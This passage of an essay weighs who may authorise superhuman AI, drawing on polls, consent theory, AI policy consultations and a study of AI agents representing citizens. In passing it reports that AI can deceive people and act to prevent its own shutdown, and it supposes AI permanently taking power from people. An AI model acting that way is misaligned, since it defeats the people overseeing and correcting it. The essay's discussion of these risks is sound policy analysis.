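The poll is open to question because most respondents had probably never considered the issue before. They first read a description of superhuman AI, which included the claim that many researchers thought it could follow within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. They then approved of nearly every reason offered for or against developing it. Sixty-seven percent said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent said that possible human extinction was a good reason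 not to. Such answers may also commit people to little. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll listed by AI Impacts, 50 percent agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat but only 32 percent opposed AI research, so at least 18 percent agreed about the threat without opposing the research.

The institute could answer that better-informed people were more worried. Among those who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 72 percent were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the correct answers, such as that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, give anyone who believes them a reason to be cautious. And people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open than others to unrestricted development.

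The same doubts apply to polls that seem to favor speed. Most Americans told YouGov that the country had to develop AI faster than China, but that answer is no more a mandate for superhuman AI than the institute's poll is for a ban.

Müller and Spielkamp work at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they say they would rather people debate who controls existing AI than the risk of extinction. In their view, extinction looks like a neutral concern because almost everyone opposes it, so focusing on it lets companies and officials offer technical solutions while avoiding the harder work of democratic legitimation. But they also want people to stop treating AGI as inevitable and treat it as an outcome that policy can promote or avoid, which is close to what the statement's signatories want.

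### Why an irreversible risk is different

The comparison with electricity works only if people can correct their mistakes. A democracy can let companies try something, see who gets hurt and then change the law. Losing voters can accept this because they may win next time, and injured people can go to court. If superhuman AI killed everyone or permanently took power from people, they couldn't correct the mistake through a later vote or lawsuit. People who think that is a real possibility therefore have to seek agreement beforehand.

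Customers can't give that agreement for everyone else. Scharpf traces the idea of government by consensus to a maxim of Roman law, *volenti non fit iniuria*, which means that someone who has consented to something, as a mountaineer consents to the risk of falling, can't claim damages for it. A farmer in Kenya has not consented to anything a laboratory in San Francisco does.

She also has no vote in the United States. Scharpf worried about a mild version of this problem in the 1990s, when the German central bank's interest rates affected unemployment in France even though nobody there had authorized them. Superhuman AI would be an extreme version. Even if Congress approved it after a long debate and with every American's support, about 96 percent of the people at risk would have had no part in the decision.

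Taken literally, though, requiring everyone's consent would let a single person stop anything. Scharpf recognized this weakness, warning that seeking consensus can prevent any effective solution. Delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it. If superhuman AI would cure cancer, some patients would die because of a ban, and their deaths are also irreversible. In the institute's poll, 58 percent called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

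A later government can lift a ban on superhuman AI but can't undo an extinction, which is a good reason to demand broader agreement before building it than before postponing it. How much broader depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten should want far more than an ordinary majority, while someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will see no reason to treat AI differently from other software.

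Even broad agreement might not be well informed. *The Compulsory Imaginary* points out that people can only deliberate about trade-offs they can know in advance, and they can't know the ones at the frontier of AGI. But even if voters can't predict what superhuman AI would do, they can debate who may authorize it, what evidence that person must have, and who can order a halt.

### Participation between elections

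Governments can also involve the public without an election, often by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three attempts to do this for AI.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Publishing the weights of powerful AI models | Safe and responsible AI | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
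| Open for comment | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 29 January–6 February 2024 |
| Comments | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% of published comments | Academics, 57.5% |
| Government's answer | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it | A detailed response five months later | A final roadmap six days later, with no changes highlighted |

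The American consultation drew about one comment for every million people. The agency had asked 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow others to run it. It announced the consultation mainly in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, which few people read outside their work. In Colombia, only one of the 73 respondents counted as an individual unconnected to an institution.

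Australia did more to reach people. Its officials held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and a series of roundtables. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that a scandal may also have encouraged people to comment on AI. At the time, an official inquiry was reporting on Robodebt, an automated program that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That is a little harsh on Australia, which answered particular submissions and set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards after people asked for specialized oversight. But none of the consultations was about whether anyone should build superhuman AI, and their participants were too few and too unrepresentative to show what the public would have said.

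A citizens' assembly might do better than polls on that question. Its organizers choose a cross-section of the public, usually by lot, and give the members time to hear from experts and argue with one another before making recommendations. This would deal with the main weakness of polls, which is that people answer before they have thought about the subject. But an assembly involves few people, and the rest of the country may never hear about it.

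Google DeepMind researchers have tested a way to include many more people in decisions about AI policy. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent interview each participant and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The 746 participants, all in the United States, each tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Even when participants joined the discussion themselves, all the other members were AI agents, so the experiment doesn't compare agents with an ordinary meeting of citizens.

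The researchers say that being represented by an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part in person. That figure comes from one questionnaire, and on the 10-point scale, being represented by an agent closed only a little over half of the gap.

It is less clear that the results were fair. In about 6,000 further discussions among agents speaking for simulated people, an agent had more influence on the final budget if it spoke later or was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also moved the outcome more than those running on the four rival models. A citizen's influence could therefore depend on which company's model spoke for her, even in decisions about regulating those companies. The agents had a different problem when they drafted policies in words, because they agreed so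 readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round.

Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate such a system. One complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". The method might help officials collect views on technical details, but nobody has used it to ask whether a company should build superhuman AI, and no government had to follow the answers.

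### Rules that nobody debated

A lack of public debate can undermine rules on AI as well as companies' claim to a right to build it. Abiri warns that even AI systems that perform well can meet resistance and a regulatory backlash if people don't accept their authority. A safety law could fail for the same reason. If voters have never heard why it exists, few will defend it when a company or a new president wants it repealed.

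President Biden's executive order on AI may show that policies voters never debated are easy to reverse, since Trump lost no obvious support by revoking it. But any president can revoke an executive order, so the order's legal form mostly explains why it was easy to reverse. The White House Accord is even weaker, because it rests on promises between a president and a few executives. State laws on frontier AI are harder to reverse, but they also passed with little public attention.

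Debate doesn't guarantee that a law will last, while an obscure law can survive because nobody cares enough to remove it. Americans argued about banning alcohol for decades and wrote the ban into their Constitution, then repealed it less than 14 years after it took effect. AI laws are too new to show which pattern they will follow.

A law that slowed frontier development would probably need public understanding more than most laws, because people would notice its drawbacks but not any disaster it prevented. Investors would see their shares fall, and patients would hear about cures that might have come sooner. If Congress had passed the law without much public debate, it would have to start explaining the danger just when people wanted to know why a foreign company had the better model.
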